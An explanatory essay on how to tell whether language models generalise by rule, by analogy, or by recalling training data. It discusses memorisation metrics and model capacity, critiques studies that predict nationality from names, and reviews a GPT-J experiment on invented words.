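# Inductive inference in language models: generalising from training patterns or recalling similar cases

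## Three ways a language model can reach a right answer

Inductive inference means drawing a general pattern from observed examples and applying it to a case that was not among them. Someone who has met a dozen Finns with surnames ending in "-nen" and then guesses that a stranger called Korhonen is Finnish has made an inductive inference. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often give answers that look like inductive inferences. But they learn from so much text that it is hard to know which questions are new to them. When a model correctly answers a question that looks new, it may have applied a general pattern, recalled that very case from its training text, or drawn on a few similar cases.

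The same training procedure can produce all of these. A language model computes a probability for every token (a word or fragment of a word) that could come next in a text. Training runs through a large body of text and, at each position, adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that fix what it computes) to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The penalty at each position is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to that token. Developers call the first and largest stage of training pretraining, and usually follow it with fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples.

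The penalty falls when the model predicts the right token, whatever method it uses. Suppose the text contains the sentence "Zlatan Ibrahimović is a Swedish footballer". One way to improve the prediction of "Swedish" is to adjust the weights until the exact words before it produce that token, in which case the model has in effect stored the text. But the same weights also process every other sentence, and the model represents tokens as lists of numbers that become similar for words used in similar contexts. An adjustment for one name therefore also shifts the predictions for names like it. If thousands of sentences pair the ending "-ović" with the same few countries, linking the ending to those countries lowers the penalty on all of them at once and takes up much less of the model than thousands of separate entries.

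That gives three explanations for a right answer. In *recall*, the model produces the answer because that very case was in the training text. In *generalisation by analogy*, it answers a new case from its similarity to particular stored cases. In *generalisation by rule*, it answers a new case by a pattern that no longer depends on which particular examples taught it. Here is what each would predict, working alone, when someone asks for a person's nationality:

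| | Zlatan Ibrahimović, the footballer | An Ibrahimović whom no text mentions | "Drelmović", an invented surname |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Swedish | Nothing better than a guess at a common nationality | The same blind guess |
| Analogy | Swedish, since he is his own closest match | Swedish or Bosnian, depending on which Ibrahimovićs are stored and how strongly | Whatever the most similar stored surnames suggest, very likely a country of the former Yugoslavia |
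| Rule | A country of the former Yugoslavia (wrong) | A country of the former Yugoslavia | A country of the former Yugoslavia |

The footballer is an exception to the pattern, so a model could not have reached the right answer, "Swedish", from the ending of his name alone. The invented name rules out recall if the name is absent from the training text, but analogy and rule still give the same answer.

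Analogy and rule are both inductive, since both go from observed cases to an unobserved one, but an answer reached by analogy depends more on the particular cases. Replacing every stored Ibrahimović with other "-ović" names from the same countries could change the answer reached by analogy but not the one reached by rule.

Right answers alone can't show which of the three ways a model used, because on most questions all the explanations that apply predict the same answer. More data of the same kind doesn't help, because a learner's examples never fully determine how it will extend them to new cases. Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2021) make this point in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, and propose a test item for which a rule and an analogy (cognitive psychologists say "exemplar-based") lead to different predictions. A learner sees a green diamond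 labelled "dax", and a purple circle and a purple diamond both labelled "fep", and must then label a green circle. A learner that uses a rule will call it a dax, because diamonds have carried both labels and only colour separates them. A learner that goes by overall similarity has no clear answer, because the green circle shares its colour with a dax and its shape with a fep.

In tests of language models, recall is usually discussed as contamination, which means that test items or their answers appear in the training data. A model can score highly on a contaminated test without having learned any general method. The obvious check is to search the training data for the test items, but this finds only matching text and would miss a semantic duplicate (the same problem in different words). Recall can also be partial. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren et al., 2026), a survey, describes work on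 "mosaic memory", in which a model pieces a sequence together from several training passages that only partly overlap with it. Whether to call that recall or a very local kind of analogy is partly a matter of taste.

### Taking one item out

The most direct way to find out whether an answer depends on a training item is to remove the item and train again. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, turned this into a measure. For a training item $x$,

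$$\text{mem}(x) = \underbrace{\text{mean score on } x}_{\text{models trained with } x} \; - \; \underbrace{\text{mean score on } x}_{\text{models trained without } x}$$

In an invented example, models average 0.9 on each of two items when trained with that item. Models trained without the first item average 0.8 on it, so its counterfactual memorisation is 0.1, and the models would have done nearly as well had they never seen it. Models trained without the second item average 0.1 on it, so its counterfactual memorisation is 0.8, and nearly all of the success comes from having had that item in training. Someone who tested only a finished model would miss this difference, because it would score 0.9 on both items.

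Training a separate pair of models for every document would take too much compute, and random variation between training runs would hide the effect of a single document. Zhang and colleagues instead trained 400 small models (about 112 million adjustable weights each) on each of three text collections. Each model trained on a random quarter of about two million documents, so for any given document, roughly 100 models had trained on it and 300 had not. This let them use the same 400 models to test every document. They measured the share of next tokens predicted correctly and compared the averages for the two groups. The difference was 0.65 for an old press notice in capital letters, 0.28 for a news story about one school's disciplinary case, and about 0.04 for stock-option notices that differ only in the company and the figures.

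A low score is harder to interpret than a high one as evidence about induction. Those option notices score low partly because near-copies of each notice stayed in the training data of the models that were meant to be trained without it. Among documents with near-duplicates, those with more copies tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.39). Zhang and colleagues see this as an advantage, since they wanted to filter out common knowledge such as "Paris is a city in France". But a model that gets Paris right is surely recalling the fact, though not from any particular document. Documents too garbled for any model to predict also score near zero. So a low score shows only that the model did about as well without that one document, not that it inferred anything.

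The same subtraction works across items. The counterfactual influence of $x$ on another item $x'$ is the difference between the model's score on $x'$ when trained with $x$ and its score when trained without it. An answer reached by analogy to particular stored cases should get worse when those cases are removed, which this measure could detect. In the experiments, most unseen documents received almost no influence from any single training document, and the strongest pairs were nearly identical texts. This doesn't show that the model used rules, because an answer based on resemblance to two thousand stored names would also depend very little on any one of them.

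### High probability is a poor sign of memorisation

Nobody is going to retrain a commercial model 400 times, so researchers have often used a shortcut: give the model the opening of a training passage, and if it assigns a high probability to the exact continuation, count the passage as memorised. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, explain what goes wrong. Write $p$ for the opening (the prefix) and $s$ for the continuation (the suffix). By Bayes' rule,

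$$P(s \mid p) = P(s) \cdot \frac{P(p \mid s)}{P(p)}$$

The left-hand side can be large because the fraction is large, which means that this suffix goes with this prefix in particular, or because $P(s)$ is large, which means that the suffix is likely after almost anything. Their example is the prefix "The murder was committed by" followed by the suffix "John Doe". The name is such a common placeholder that a model could give it a high probability even if it was never trained on the sentence.

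They therefore count a passage as memorised only if $P(s \mid p)$ exceeds one threshold *and* the ratio $P(s \mid p)/P(s)$ exceeds another. To estimate $P(s)$, they prompt the model with 5,000 openings drawn at random from the training data and average the probability of the suffix across these. The ratios vary widely. The phrase "tributary to Saginaw Bay" scores 2.9, while "misguided members of the Autonomie Club" scores over 3,000. In the largest Llama and OPT models they tested (two families of openly released models), between 55% and 90% of the passages that met the first condition failed the second. Even in a collection where each passage occurred only once in the training data, about 40% failed.

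The metric's main advantage is that it needs no retraining. It correlates fairly well with counterfactual memorisation (0.71), but that figure comes from only 50 passages and a small model, and the counts depend on the choice of second threshold.

The prior-aware metric is good at ruling out stock phrases as evidence of memorisation, but it can't distinguish a stored answer from a computed one. The ratio measures whether a suffix is specific to its prefix, and a correctly computed answer is also specific to its prefix. Suppose the training text contains "The letters of 'lamp' in reverse order are p, m, a, l". A model that can reverse any word will give that suffix a high probability here and a tiny one elsewhere, so the metric will classify the passage as memorised.

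### How much a model can store

We might be able to rule out recall by calculation if models lacked the capacity to store so many cases. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) gives the best-known estimate of that capacity, about 3.6 bits per parameter for models built like GPT. The 2026 conference version, *How much can language models memorize?* by Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, keeps this main figure.

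Morris and colleagues measured how much a model can store by training it on random data. Random sequences contain no pattern, so a model can predict them only by storing them. If each answer is one of 64 equally likely symbols, specifying it takes 6 bits, and a model that gets 1,000 such answers right with full confidence has stored 6,000 bits. As the random datasets get larger, the total eventually stops growing, and that ceiling is the model's capacity. For data that does have patterns, they distinguish *unintended memorisation* (information about the specific dataset) from *generalisation* (information about the process that generated the data). Across hundreds of models, from 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters, they report that models memorise until their capacity is full, and that once the data exceeds it, unintended memorisation falls as the models begin to generalise.

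At 3.6 bits per parameter, the largest of those models could hold 5.4 billion bits, or about 675 megabytes. That is far too little for a verbatim copy of the trillions of tokens used to train a modern model, but plenty for any particular set of facts. Picking one of 200 countries takes under 8 bits, so the same space would hold nationalities for some 700 million names if the model stored nothing else. Capacity limits therefore rule out a model recalling everything, but they give almost no evidence about whether it recalled a single answer.

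The figure also depends on the setup. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, arrived at 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, used the random-data method on another family of small models and got 0.785. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, argue that earlier studies underestimated capacity because they trained too briefly and tuned too little. With up to 40,000 exposures per fact, they found that the number of random facts a one-layer model can hold grows exponentially with its width (the length of the lists of numbers it works with). However, their vocabulary grows with the number of facts, and so does the table of token representations, so the result applies to width and not to the total parameter count. They also found that patterns in the data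 save space, since models fit more facts when some follow from others, for instance when a relation always holds in both directions.

What happens before capacity runs out is more contested. Song and Ye trained small models on division in modular arithmetic (where numbers wrap round, as hours do on a clock) and found that models with room to store the whole training set often generalised straight away regardless. Their explanation is a race. Small models are slow to memorise, so the general solution arrives first. Larger ones memorise quickly and generalise only afterwards, a delay known as grokking. (The 2025 abstract of Morris and colleagues used that word for what begins when capacity fills; the 2026 one drops it.)

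Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, go further and argue that generalisation comes first and memorisation later. They trained small models on an artificial language whose grammar they knew exactly, so they could calculate that someone who knew the grammar perfectly, but not which strings were in the training set, would need 20.93 bits to specify a string. A model that needs fewer bits for a training string must be using information about which strings it was trained on. Early in training, the number of bits needed for training and held-out strings fell together towards 20.93. Later, in the largest of the three models, it fell below 20.93 for training strings but rose for held-out strings.

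Morris and colleagues varied the amount of data, whereas Wang and colleagues followed single models through time, so their results conflict less than they may seem to. The late memorisation also came after up to 128 passes over the same strings, far more than developers of large models usually make over their data. Still, Wang and colleagues' result is evidence against the simple account in which a model begins to generalise only when it has no room left to memorise.

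### Learning in weights and learning in context

Everything so far concerns what training leaves in the weights. A model can also pick up a task from examples in the prompt, the text it receives when someone uses it. If a user shows it four invented words with their labels and asks about a fifth, it will often continue the pattern, even though its weights have not changed. This is called in-context learning. Because examples in the prompt are a second possible source for an answer, a test of what a model learned from its training text has to exclude them or account for them separately.

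The two kinds of learning may not even generalise in the same way. Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, ran the dax-and-fep design on transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, with abstract patterns in place of coloured shapes. When small models learned the labels through training, they answered the critical item by the rule every time. When the examples stood in the prompt instead, the models split evenly between the two labels, as pure analogy predicts. (Dasgupta and colleagues had found standard neural networks of other types to be mostly exemplar-based even when they learned through training, so the rule-like result is no general law of neural networks.)

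A 70-billion-parameter model pretrained on web text was partly rule-based when its prompt paired colour and shape words with nonsense labels, while a 1-billion-parameter model generalised almost entirely by similarity. Chan and colleagues suspect that large models become more rule-based because language is full of rule-like structure. Small models did become rule-based in context after training on sequences that required it. The researchers did not test how the pretrained models generalise from their weights, which would have required controlling the training data and retraining at full scale.

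## Guessing nationality from a name

A surname is evidence about nationality, but it rarely settles the matter. Take the ending "-enko", with invented counts. Suppose a body of text mentions 3,000 Ukrainians, 10,000 Russians and 1,000 Belarusians, and that 20% of the Ukrainians, 3% of the Russians and 10% of the Belarusians have surnames with this ending. That makes 600, 300 and 100 people. If nobody else has such a surname, Bayes' rule gives the chance that an unknown "-enko" is Ukrainian:

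$$P(\text{Ukrainian} \mid \text{-enko}) = \frac{P(\text{-enko} \mid \text{Ukrainian}) \, P(\text{Ukrainian})}{P(\text{-enko})} = \frac{600}{600 + 300 + 100} = 0.6$$

The same calculation gives 0.3 for Russian and 0.1 for Belarusian. These figures depend on how common each nationality is. In a group with equal numbers of all three, they would be about 0.61 for the top guess, 0.30 for Belarusian and 0.09 for Russian, so Belarusian would replace Russian as the second guess.

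A learner that has picked up these frequencies can make a sensible guess about someone whose surname ends in "-enko", even if no text mentions that person. But if it always answers "Ukrainian", it will be wrong for four in ten of these people, and it can't do better from the ending alone. To get the Russians right as well, it needs other clues (a first name might help) or it has to know who they are.

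### What spelling alone can do

A simple program can learn such patterns from character n-grams, runs of *n* neighbouring characters. "Bondarenko" contains the 4-grams "Bond", "onda", "ndar" and so on up to "enko". A support vector machine (SVM), a standard classifier, can learn a weight for each n-gram and each nationality. Given a new name, it adds up the weights of the name's n-grams for each nationality and picks the nationality with the highest total. After training it keeps only the weights, not the names, so it is much closer to a rule than to an analogy. It also stores no facts about any person, which makes it a useful control for a language model that may have learned a great deal about the people in the test.

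Inoshita (2026), in *Nationality and Region Prediction from Names*, ran this comparison on name2nat, a public dataset of names in Roman letters. He kept the 99 nationalities with at least 500 names and took at most 800 names from each. This gave him 75,345 names, including 7,534 in the test set. He trained six classifiers on the training portion and compared them with six ways of prompting GPT-4.1-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI that received no training on the task. The table shows the share of test names each method got right on its first answer, averaged over three runs.

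| Method | How it works | 99 nationalities | 14 regions | 6 continents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | Weights for fragments of 1 to 4 characters | 0.481 | 0.682 | 0.767 |
| fastText | Shallow network over character fragments | 0.253 | 0.459 | 0.573 |
| CNN | Network that scans for short character patterns | 0.425 | 0.637 | 0.740 |
| BiLSTM | Network that reads the name in both directions | 0.402 | 0.647 | 0.744 |
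| CANINE | Pretrained network that works on characters | 0.450 | 0.683 | 0.776 |
| XLM-RoBERTa | Network pretrained on over 100 languages | 0.446 | 0.690 | 0.780 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, zero-shot | Instructions only, no examples | 0.759 | 0.715 | 0.826 |
| Few-shot | 14 examples in the prompt | 0.730 | 0.697 | 0.854 |
| Chain-of-thought | Written analysis of the name, then an answer | 0.709 | 0.697 | 0.827 |
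| Self-consistency | Majority vote over five answers | 0.763 | 0.710 | 0.824 |
| Least-to-most | Continent, then region, then nationality | 0.619 | 0.661 | 0.832 |
| Self-reflection | First answer, then a review of it | 0.776 | 0.751 | 0.847 |

Random guessing among 99 nationalities would be right about 1% of the time, so the SVM's 48% accuracy shows that spelling carries a lot of information about nationality. The SVM's five best guesses included the right nationality for 71% of names, and GPT-4.1-mini's first guess was right more often than that.

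Inoshita attributes the difference to "world knowledge" acquired in pretraining. That is surely true in some sense, but the term covers both general patterns, such as "-enko" being a typical Ukrainian ending, and individual cases, such as one particular Bondarenko being Russian. Only a model that used the general pattern would be making an inductive inference.

The comparison is also unequal because the SVM learned from about 600 names per nationality, while GPT-4.1-mini was presumably trained on millions of names in context. GPT-4.1-mini could therefore have learned finer spelling patterns, or have more stored names to compare a new one with, without having learned about the people in the test.

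### Everyone in the test has a Wikipedia article

name2nat's documentation shows how likely recall is. Park, in *Nationality Prediction from Name*, describes building the dataset from a copy of English Wikipedia made in June 2020. He took the titles of articles in a category of births, and read each person's nationality off the most frequent nationality word among the article's categories. Park's own software even has a shortcut for these people. If a name is in Wikipedia, the program returns the listed nationality with probability 1.0, and it uses its classifier only for other names.

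Every test item is the title of a Wikipedia biography, and these biographies usually give a nationality in the first sentence. OpenAI does not publish its training data, but GPT-4.1-mini very likely trained on English Wikipedia. The whole test is contaminated in the sense of the previous section. Holding out a tenth of the names kept them out of the classifiers' training data but not the language model's.

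A small calculation shows how much recall could explain. Suppose the model recognises a fraction $r$ of the people and gets them all right, and for everyone else does exactly as well as the SVM. Then

$$r + (1 - r) \times 0.481 = 0.759$$

gives $r \approx 0.54$. If the model recognised a little over half of the people, its whole lead would follow, even if it knew no more about spelling than the SVM. The assumptions are crude (the people it recognises may have easier names than the rest), and the real fraction could be much lower if the model is better at spelling patterns. Park's classifier gives a hint about that. With 890,248 training names, nearly fifteen times as many as Inoshita used, it reached 55.1%. But it had to choose among 173 nationalities, and 27% of its test names were American, so the figures don't compare directly.

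With about 80 test names per nationality, zero-shot GPT-4.1-mini labelled 29 Uruguayans as Argentine and 25 Belarusians as Russian. Uruguayan and Argentine surnames are much the same, and there are far more Argentines, so someone going only by spelling and base rates would label nearly every Uruguayan as Argentine. The model did so for only 29, which suggests that it recalled many of the others from its training data.

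The model's errors tended to follow base rates. Its ten most common confusions include Taiwanese people labelled Chinese, Jamaicans labelled American and Paraguayans labelled Argentine. In nine of the ten, the wrong answer is the nationality with more biographies in name2nat. The same is true of six of the ten most common confusions for XLM-RoBERTa, which Inoshita trained on a capped number of names from each nationality. A recalled fact would have given the right label, so these answers probably came from a pattern or from similar names, with a bias towards nationalities that appear more often in text.

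The tenth is the most common, and it has little to do with names. The model labelled 67 of about 80 English people "British". The dataset labels people English or British according to which word Wikipedia's editors happened to use more often in the categories, which can't be worked out from a surname.

### Near misses and rare nationalities

Inoshita offers two further results as evidence of world knowledge. One is that the model's errors tend to be "near misses", with the wrong nationality but the right region, supposedly in 86.2% of cases. But that percentage includes the names whose nationality the model got right, which automatically have the right region too. In the run he analysed, GPT-4.1-mini got 1,831 nationalities wrong, and 788 of those answers (43%) were in the right region. XLM-RoBERTa made far more errors, but a similar share of them (41%) were in the right region.

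Inoshita also split the 99 nationalities into three groups of 33 by how many names the dataset held for each. Zero-shot accuracy fell from 0.794 in the most frequent group to 0.747 in the middle one and 0.725 in the least frequent. XLM-RoBERTa's accuracy fell more steeply, from 0.481 to 0.449 and 0.372, while the SVM's stayed nearly flat (0.470, 0.489, 0.469). He takes these figures to measure how well each method works on rare nationalities.

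The cap of 800 names undermines this reading. By Park's counts, 80 of the 99 nationalities reached the cap, so all 66 in the top two groups contributed exactly 800 names each. Frequency in this dataset therefore can't explain why the model's accuracy fell from the first group to the second. It also can't explain why XLM-RoBERTa tends to label Peruvians and Ecuadorians as Mexican. Inoshita attributes this to the large number of Mexicans in the training data, but Peruvians and Ecuadorians each had just as many names.

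GPT-4.1-mini never trained on these 75,345 labelled pairs, so its recall would depend on how often its pretraining text mentions each person. A better test would have sorted the test names by the length of each person's article. If accuracy were much higher for people with long articles than for people with equally typical names but one-paragraph stubs, recall would be the natural explanation.

### Why were regions harder than nationalities?

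Zero-shot, GPT-4.1-mini picked the right one of 99 nationalities for 75.9% of names, but the right one of only 14 regions for 71.5%. The region question should be easier because each nationality belongs to exactly one region, and the SVM did do better on it, with 68.2% accuracy compared with 48.1% for nationality. When Inoshita converted GPT-4.1-mini's nationality guesses into regions, 86.2% were right, so the model's direct answers about regions were less accurate than those implied by its nationality guesses.

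Inoshita suggests a ceiling effect, meaning that the model already did so well on nationalities that it had little room to improve. This could explain why the score didn't rise, but not why it fell by four points.

Recall of people could explain it. A biography might describe someone as "a Kenyan field hockey player", but it would rarely say that he comes from the region of Africa. If the model has stored the phrase, it can answer a question about nationality with the stored word, while a question about region needs a further step from Kenya to Africa. If the model fails to take that step, it would fall back on the spelling of the name. On this account, asking about region removes much of the advantage of knowing the people, and the model's score should drop towards that of the spelling-based classifiers. The score did drop, to within 0.025 of XLM-RoBERTa's.

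A more mundane explanation is that the model and the paper defined regions differently. Inoshita's scheme has only one nationality in "Northern Europe" and puts the British and the English in "Western Europe", whereas the United Nations' standard list puts Britain in Northern Europe. If GPT-4.1-mini did the same, it lost points for people whose nationality it could identify. The classifiers avoided this problem because they learned the paper's regions from some 60,000 labelled examples.

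The continent scores help to weigh the two. All four European regions fall under "Europe" there, so it no longer matters where Northern Europe ends. Converted into continents, the model's nationality guesses must be right at least 86.2% of the time, since a right region implies a right continent. Asked directly, it scored 82.6%. So the direct question cost 14.7 points with 14 regions, and at least 3.6 with six continents. If the second figure is close to that minimum, most of the loss disappears along with the disputed borders, as the mismatch predicts. (Some borders remain doubtful even then, since the paper treats the Middle East as a continent.)

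An easy check would be to give the model the 99 nationalities without names and ask for the region of each. Its errors would show how many points it loses just from matching nationalities to the wrong regions.

Either way, the odd scores weaken Inoshita's conclusion that character patterns are enough for coarse predictions. Inoshita inferred this because the gap between the model and the classifiers shrinks as the categories get coarser. But the gap shrinks mainly when the model predicts the region directly. When nationality guesses are converted into regions instead, GPT-4.1-mini leads XLM-RoBERTa by 0.862 to 0.668.

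### Asking the model for namesakes

If the model knows so many people, it might do better by recalling them explicitly. *Who Does This Name Remind You of?* (Inoshita, 2026), a follow-up on the same dataset and model, introduces a method based on this idea, called LAMA. One prompt asks GPT-4.1-mini for up to four real, famous people "who have this exact name or a very similar name", with their nationalities. A second prompt asks for athletes and entertainers. The most frequent nationality across both lists becomes the answer. If the model names no one, as happened for 17–18% of the names, it guesses the nationality directly.

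LAMA scored 0.817, against 0.776 for self-reflection, the best of the earlier prompts. In separate runs that removed parts of the method, the full version scored 0.814 and a version without the namesakes scored 0.750. Dropping one of the two prompts lowered the score by just 0.002. This looks more like redundancy between the prompts than the synergy Inoshita calls it, since either prompt alone gets nearly all of the benefit.

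This method appears to generalise by analogy, but it may also rely on recall. Inoshita compares it to a person who meets an unfamiliar Tanaka and thinks of the Tanakas they have heard of. However, the prompt allows "this exact name", and everyone in the test has a Wikipedia article, so the model can name the person it has to classify, which makes the vote indirect recall. The study doesn't separate votes based on the test person from votes based on other people with similar names, so the headline score is nearly useless as evidence about analogy.

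Santokh Singh Matharu was born in Punjab and played hockey for Kenya at the 1964 and 1968 Olympics. His name sounds Indian, and both zero-shot prompting and self-reflection produced "Indian". LAMA produced the correct answer, "Kenyan". Even with a name this unusual, the model could have reached that answer by recalling either him or a namesake, since Wikipedia also lists another Kenyan hockey player called Matharu, along with a Ugandan one, an Indian film director and a British golfer.

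LAMA's mistakes are better evidence of analogy, because recalling the right person would have avoided them. It labelled Guillermo Cerda, a Mexican, as Chilean, and Riad Hammadou, an Algerian, as French. Self-reflection got both right. Inoshita attributes the errors to more famous people with similar names, whose nationalities outweighed the correct one. One would expect an analogy to fail this way. Another common error, confusing "Guinean" people with Australians, probably comes from faulty labels. name2nat has no separate class for Papua New Guineans, so they may well be labelled "Guinean", and many Papua New Guinean rugby players have careers in Australia.

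LAMA's prompt changes the computation, so its results don't show that the model was drawing on namesakes all along. When the model writes out eight names with their nationalities, those words become part of the text from which it predicts the next ones, and a separate program then counts the votes. A zero-shot answer involves neither the list nor the count. If the model already made full use of its stored namesakes when answering directly, writing them down should have added little, but it added 6.4 points. So the direct answers don't use everything the model has stored about people, though they may still draw on some of it.

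By contrast, accuracy fell from 0.759 to 0.709 when a chain-of-thought prompt told the model to consider suffixes, sound patterns and etymology before answering. Inoshita concludes that language models are more reliable with concrete examples than with abstract rules. That seems right for this test, but everyone in it has a biography, which favours examples. With names from a telephone directory, rules could easily work better than examples.

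LAMA scored 85.7% when asked directly for one of 14 regions, and 89.1% when its nationality answers were converted into regions. That gap is only 3.4 points, compared with 14.7 for zero-shot prompting. If the model was labelling each recalled person with a region, and divided the world into regions the same way as before, the mismatch should have lowered LAMA's score just as much. The smaller gap supports the idea that the zero-shot region question doesn't prompt the model to recall the people. Probably both explanations are partly right, but the published scores don't show how much each contributes.

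### People without a biography

The obvious remedy is to test models on people whom the training text hardly mentions. Staufer and Morehouse (2026) came close to this in a privacy study, *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* They built a browser tool that shows people what GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model, associates with their name, and 303 EU residents tried it on themselves. GPT-4o reached at least 60% accuracy on 11 of 50 personal features, including gender, hair colour and languages spoken.

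A participant gives the tool a name and the true answer, such as "Polish" for native language. The tool shortens that answer to "Po" and asks GPT-4o to complete the last word of a sentence such as "Anna Kowalska's native language is Po". It does this with five wordings, then repeats them with 20 random pairs of letters in place of "Po", which makes 105 requests. GPT-4o may ignore the letters it gets. For each request, the tool compares the completion with one where "This person" replaces the name, so that words likely for anybody count for less. The completions that come up most often and with the highest probability become the model's guesses.

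According to PPC Land (2026), a trade news site that reported on the study, the guesses about native language were right 77.8% of the time. The participants lived in 19 countries, so always guessing the same language is unlikely to have been as accurate. The same clues in a name bear on nationality, though it can differ from native language.

Two other results in PPC Land's report fit the idea that GPT-4o was applying a general pattern better than the idea that it was recalling individuals. Its guesses were right 50.3% of the time for participants who thought their name revealed their national background, and 28.4% of the time for those who didn't. How common the name was made little difference (50.0% for common names, 45.6% for rare ones). If GPT-4o had been recalling individual people, a rare name should have helped, since it identifies one person among the millions in the training text.

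Recall is still possible, though. Accuracy was 60.8% for features that participants had made visible online and 32.2% for the rest. GPT-4o's training data may have included information about these people, or people may just tend to post things that are easy to guess anyway.

The more serious problem is that the questions depend partly on the true answer. Very few languages, Polish and Portuguese among them, begin with "Po", and many of the random pairs begin no language at all. The 77.8% is therefore not the accuracy of an open guess, and it may be much too high. The comparison with "This person" removes some of this advantage. A cleaner control would keep the letters and swap the names between participants. If the guesses for a Pole stayed "Polish" with a Spaniard's name in the sentence, they would be coming from the letters rather than the name.

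### Names that belong to nobody

An invented name rules out recall of the person. Staufer and Morehouse made 100 such names by recombining common first and last names from different origins and filtering out matches with real people. They tested eight models on these and on 100 famous people. The models' answers converged on a single value much less for the invented people than for the famous ones. Answers were more consistent for features that correlate with names, such as native language, than for features almost unrelated to names, such as a godparent. This is what one would expect if models can infer features from a name even when there is no person to recall.

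Consistent answers can still be wrong, and an invented person has no nationality to check them against. The parts of these names are also real, so a model can connect a common Polish surname with Poland because thousands of Poles have it, without having learned anything about endings. *When the Text Is Silent* checked its control names against Wikidata, the structured database linked to Wikipedia, to rule out notable people, but this doesn't exclude ordinary people with the same names. A stricter test would use surnames that nobody has, like "Drelmović", and compare the model's guesses with those of people who know the region. Researchers have run more tests of this kind with invented words than with invented names.

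In *NameBERT*, Ming, Shi and Hu (2026) had a language model generate names for a given country instead of guessing the country from a name. They were training a fast classifier on names from a large open database of academic publications, and used the generated names to add examples for countries that had few. The added names improved the classifier's performance greatly when the test included generated names, and modestly on real names from those countries.

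The large gains show mainly that the classifier learned which names the language model associates with each nationality. The modest lift is the better evidence because it shows that these associations are at least partly correct. It doesn't show that the generated names were new. A model asked for Zambian names, for example, can reproduce real ones from its training text, and those would help a classifier just as much.

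### When the pattern is wrong about someone

A pattern that holds on average is systematically wrong about some people. The "-enko" rule fails for every Russian and Belarusian whose surname has that ending. In Inoshita's test, GPT-4.1-mini labelled Jordan Williams, who is Welsh, as American and Francis Zé, who is Cameroonian, as French. The people most likely to be misclassified are migrants, their descendants, and citizens of countries where people's names resemble those used in a larger neighbour or a former colonial power.

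Such an error lowers a benchmark score by only a fraction of a point, but a chatbot that adjusts its suggestions to where it assumes the user is from may keep giving a Kenyan called Singh answers meant for an Indian. Pawar, Arora and colleagues study this kind of presumption in *Presumed cultural identity* (2025), which examines how names shape language models' responses. Results may also depend on using a name as the cue, as the title of *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) indicates.

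## Invented words and deleted sentence patterns

English commonly turns adjectives into nouns by adding "-ity" or "-ness", as in "sensitivity" and "selfishness". Speakers can also do this with an adjective they have never seen, such as the invented "pepulative", by choosing between "pepulativity" and "pepulativeness". A language model has to make the same choice, and it can't recall the answer if its training text contains neither noun.

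Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025), in *Derivational morphology reveals analogical generalization in large language models*, ran this test on GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, trained on a public text collection called the Pile. They invented 50 adjectives for each of four endings (-able, -ish, -ive and -ous) and checked that neither the adjectives nor the nouns formed from them occurred in the Pile. They then gave GPT-J twelve prompts, such as "Turn the given adjective into a noun", and counted the noun it assigned the higher probability as its choice.

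### A rule learner and a similarity learner

Because the Pile is public, Hofmann and colleagues could also fit two much simpler programs to the same words GPT-J had trained on. Both come from cognitive psychology and linguistics, where researchers use them to model how people form words.

The rule-based model, the Minimal Generalization Learner, starts from pairs such as "sensitive" and "sensitivity". It finds the sounds that several pairs share and uses them to form progressively broader rules, such as "add -ity after -tive". Each rule's reliability score is the share of words it could apply to that follow it, lowered when there are few such words. For a new adjective, the model applies the most reliable rule that fits.

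The similarity-based one, the Generalized Context Model, has no rules. It stores every pair and compares a new adjective $x$ with all of them:

$$\text{score}(\text{-ness}) = \sum_{w \text{ takes -ness}} n_w \times \text{similarity}(x, w)$$

It computes the same sum for -ity and chooses the suffix with the higher score. Similarity is measured by sound, and a few words that sound very similar can outweigh many that sound less similar. The weight $n_w$ can be 1 for every noun (counting types) or the number of times the noun occurs in the text (counting tokens). The rule learner also has a type version and a token version.

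For "pepulative", the most reliable rule that fits is "-ity after -tive", whether each word counts once or every occurrence counts, so the rule learner produces "pepulativity". The similarity learner also produces "pepulativity" when each word counts once, because adjectives ending in "-lative" have 88 nouns in -ity and 27 in -ness in the Pile. When every occurrence counts, it switches to "pepulativeness", because several close neighbours have frequent nouns in -ness. One very close neighbour is "manipulative", and the Pile contains "manipulativeness" 1,544 times but "manipulativity" only 26 times. GPT-J also chose "pepulativeness".

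The table shows how often each version made the same choice as GPT-J across the invented adjectives.

| Ending | Nouns in the Pile (-ity / -ness) | Rules, types | Rules, tokens | Similarity, types | Similarity, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| -able | 11,081 / 1,034 | 0.893 | 0.893 | 0.893 | 0.893 |
| -ish | 0 / 1,502 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| -ive | 4,508 / 2,438 | 0.658 | 0.662 | 0.622 | 0.688 |
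| -ous | 1,372 / 2,450 | 0.657 | 0.613 | 0.610 | 0.703 |

For -able and -ish, all four versions make identical predictions (always -ity after -able, always -ness after -ish), so these adjectives can't show which kind of learner GPT-J resembles. Earlier studies had mostly looked at regular patterns like these, such as subject-verb agreement. The -ive and -ous adjectives are more useful because the two learners agree on only 54% of them. The similarity learner that counts tokens fits GPT-J best on these adjectives, and Hofmann and colleagues conclude that GPT-J forms the nouns by analogy.

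The similarity learner's lead is small, though. On -ive, the best similarity learner beats the best rule learner by 0.026, or about one word in 50, which is not statistically significant. On -ous, the lead is about two words in 50. When both learners count each word once, the rule learner fits GPT-J better on both endings. Even the best similarity learner disagrees with GPT-J on three words in ten, compared with five for random guessing. The test therefore counts against this particular rule learner as a full account of GPT-J, but a program with different rules might do as well as the similarity learner.

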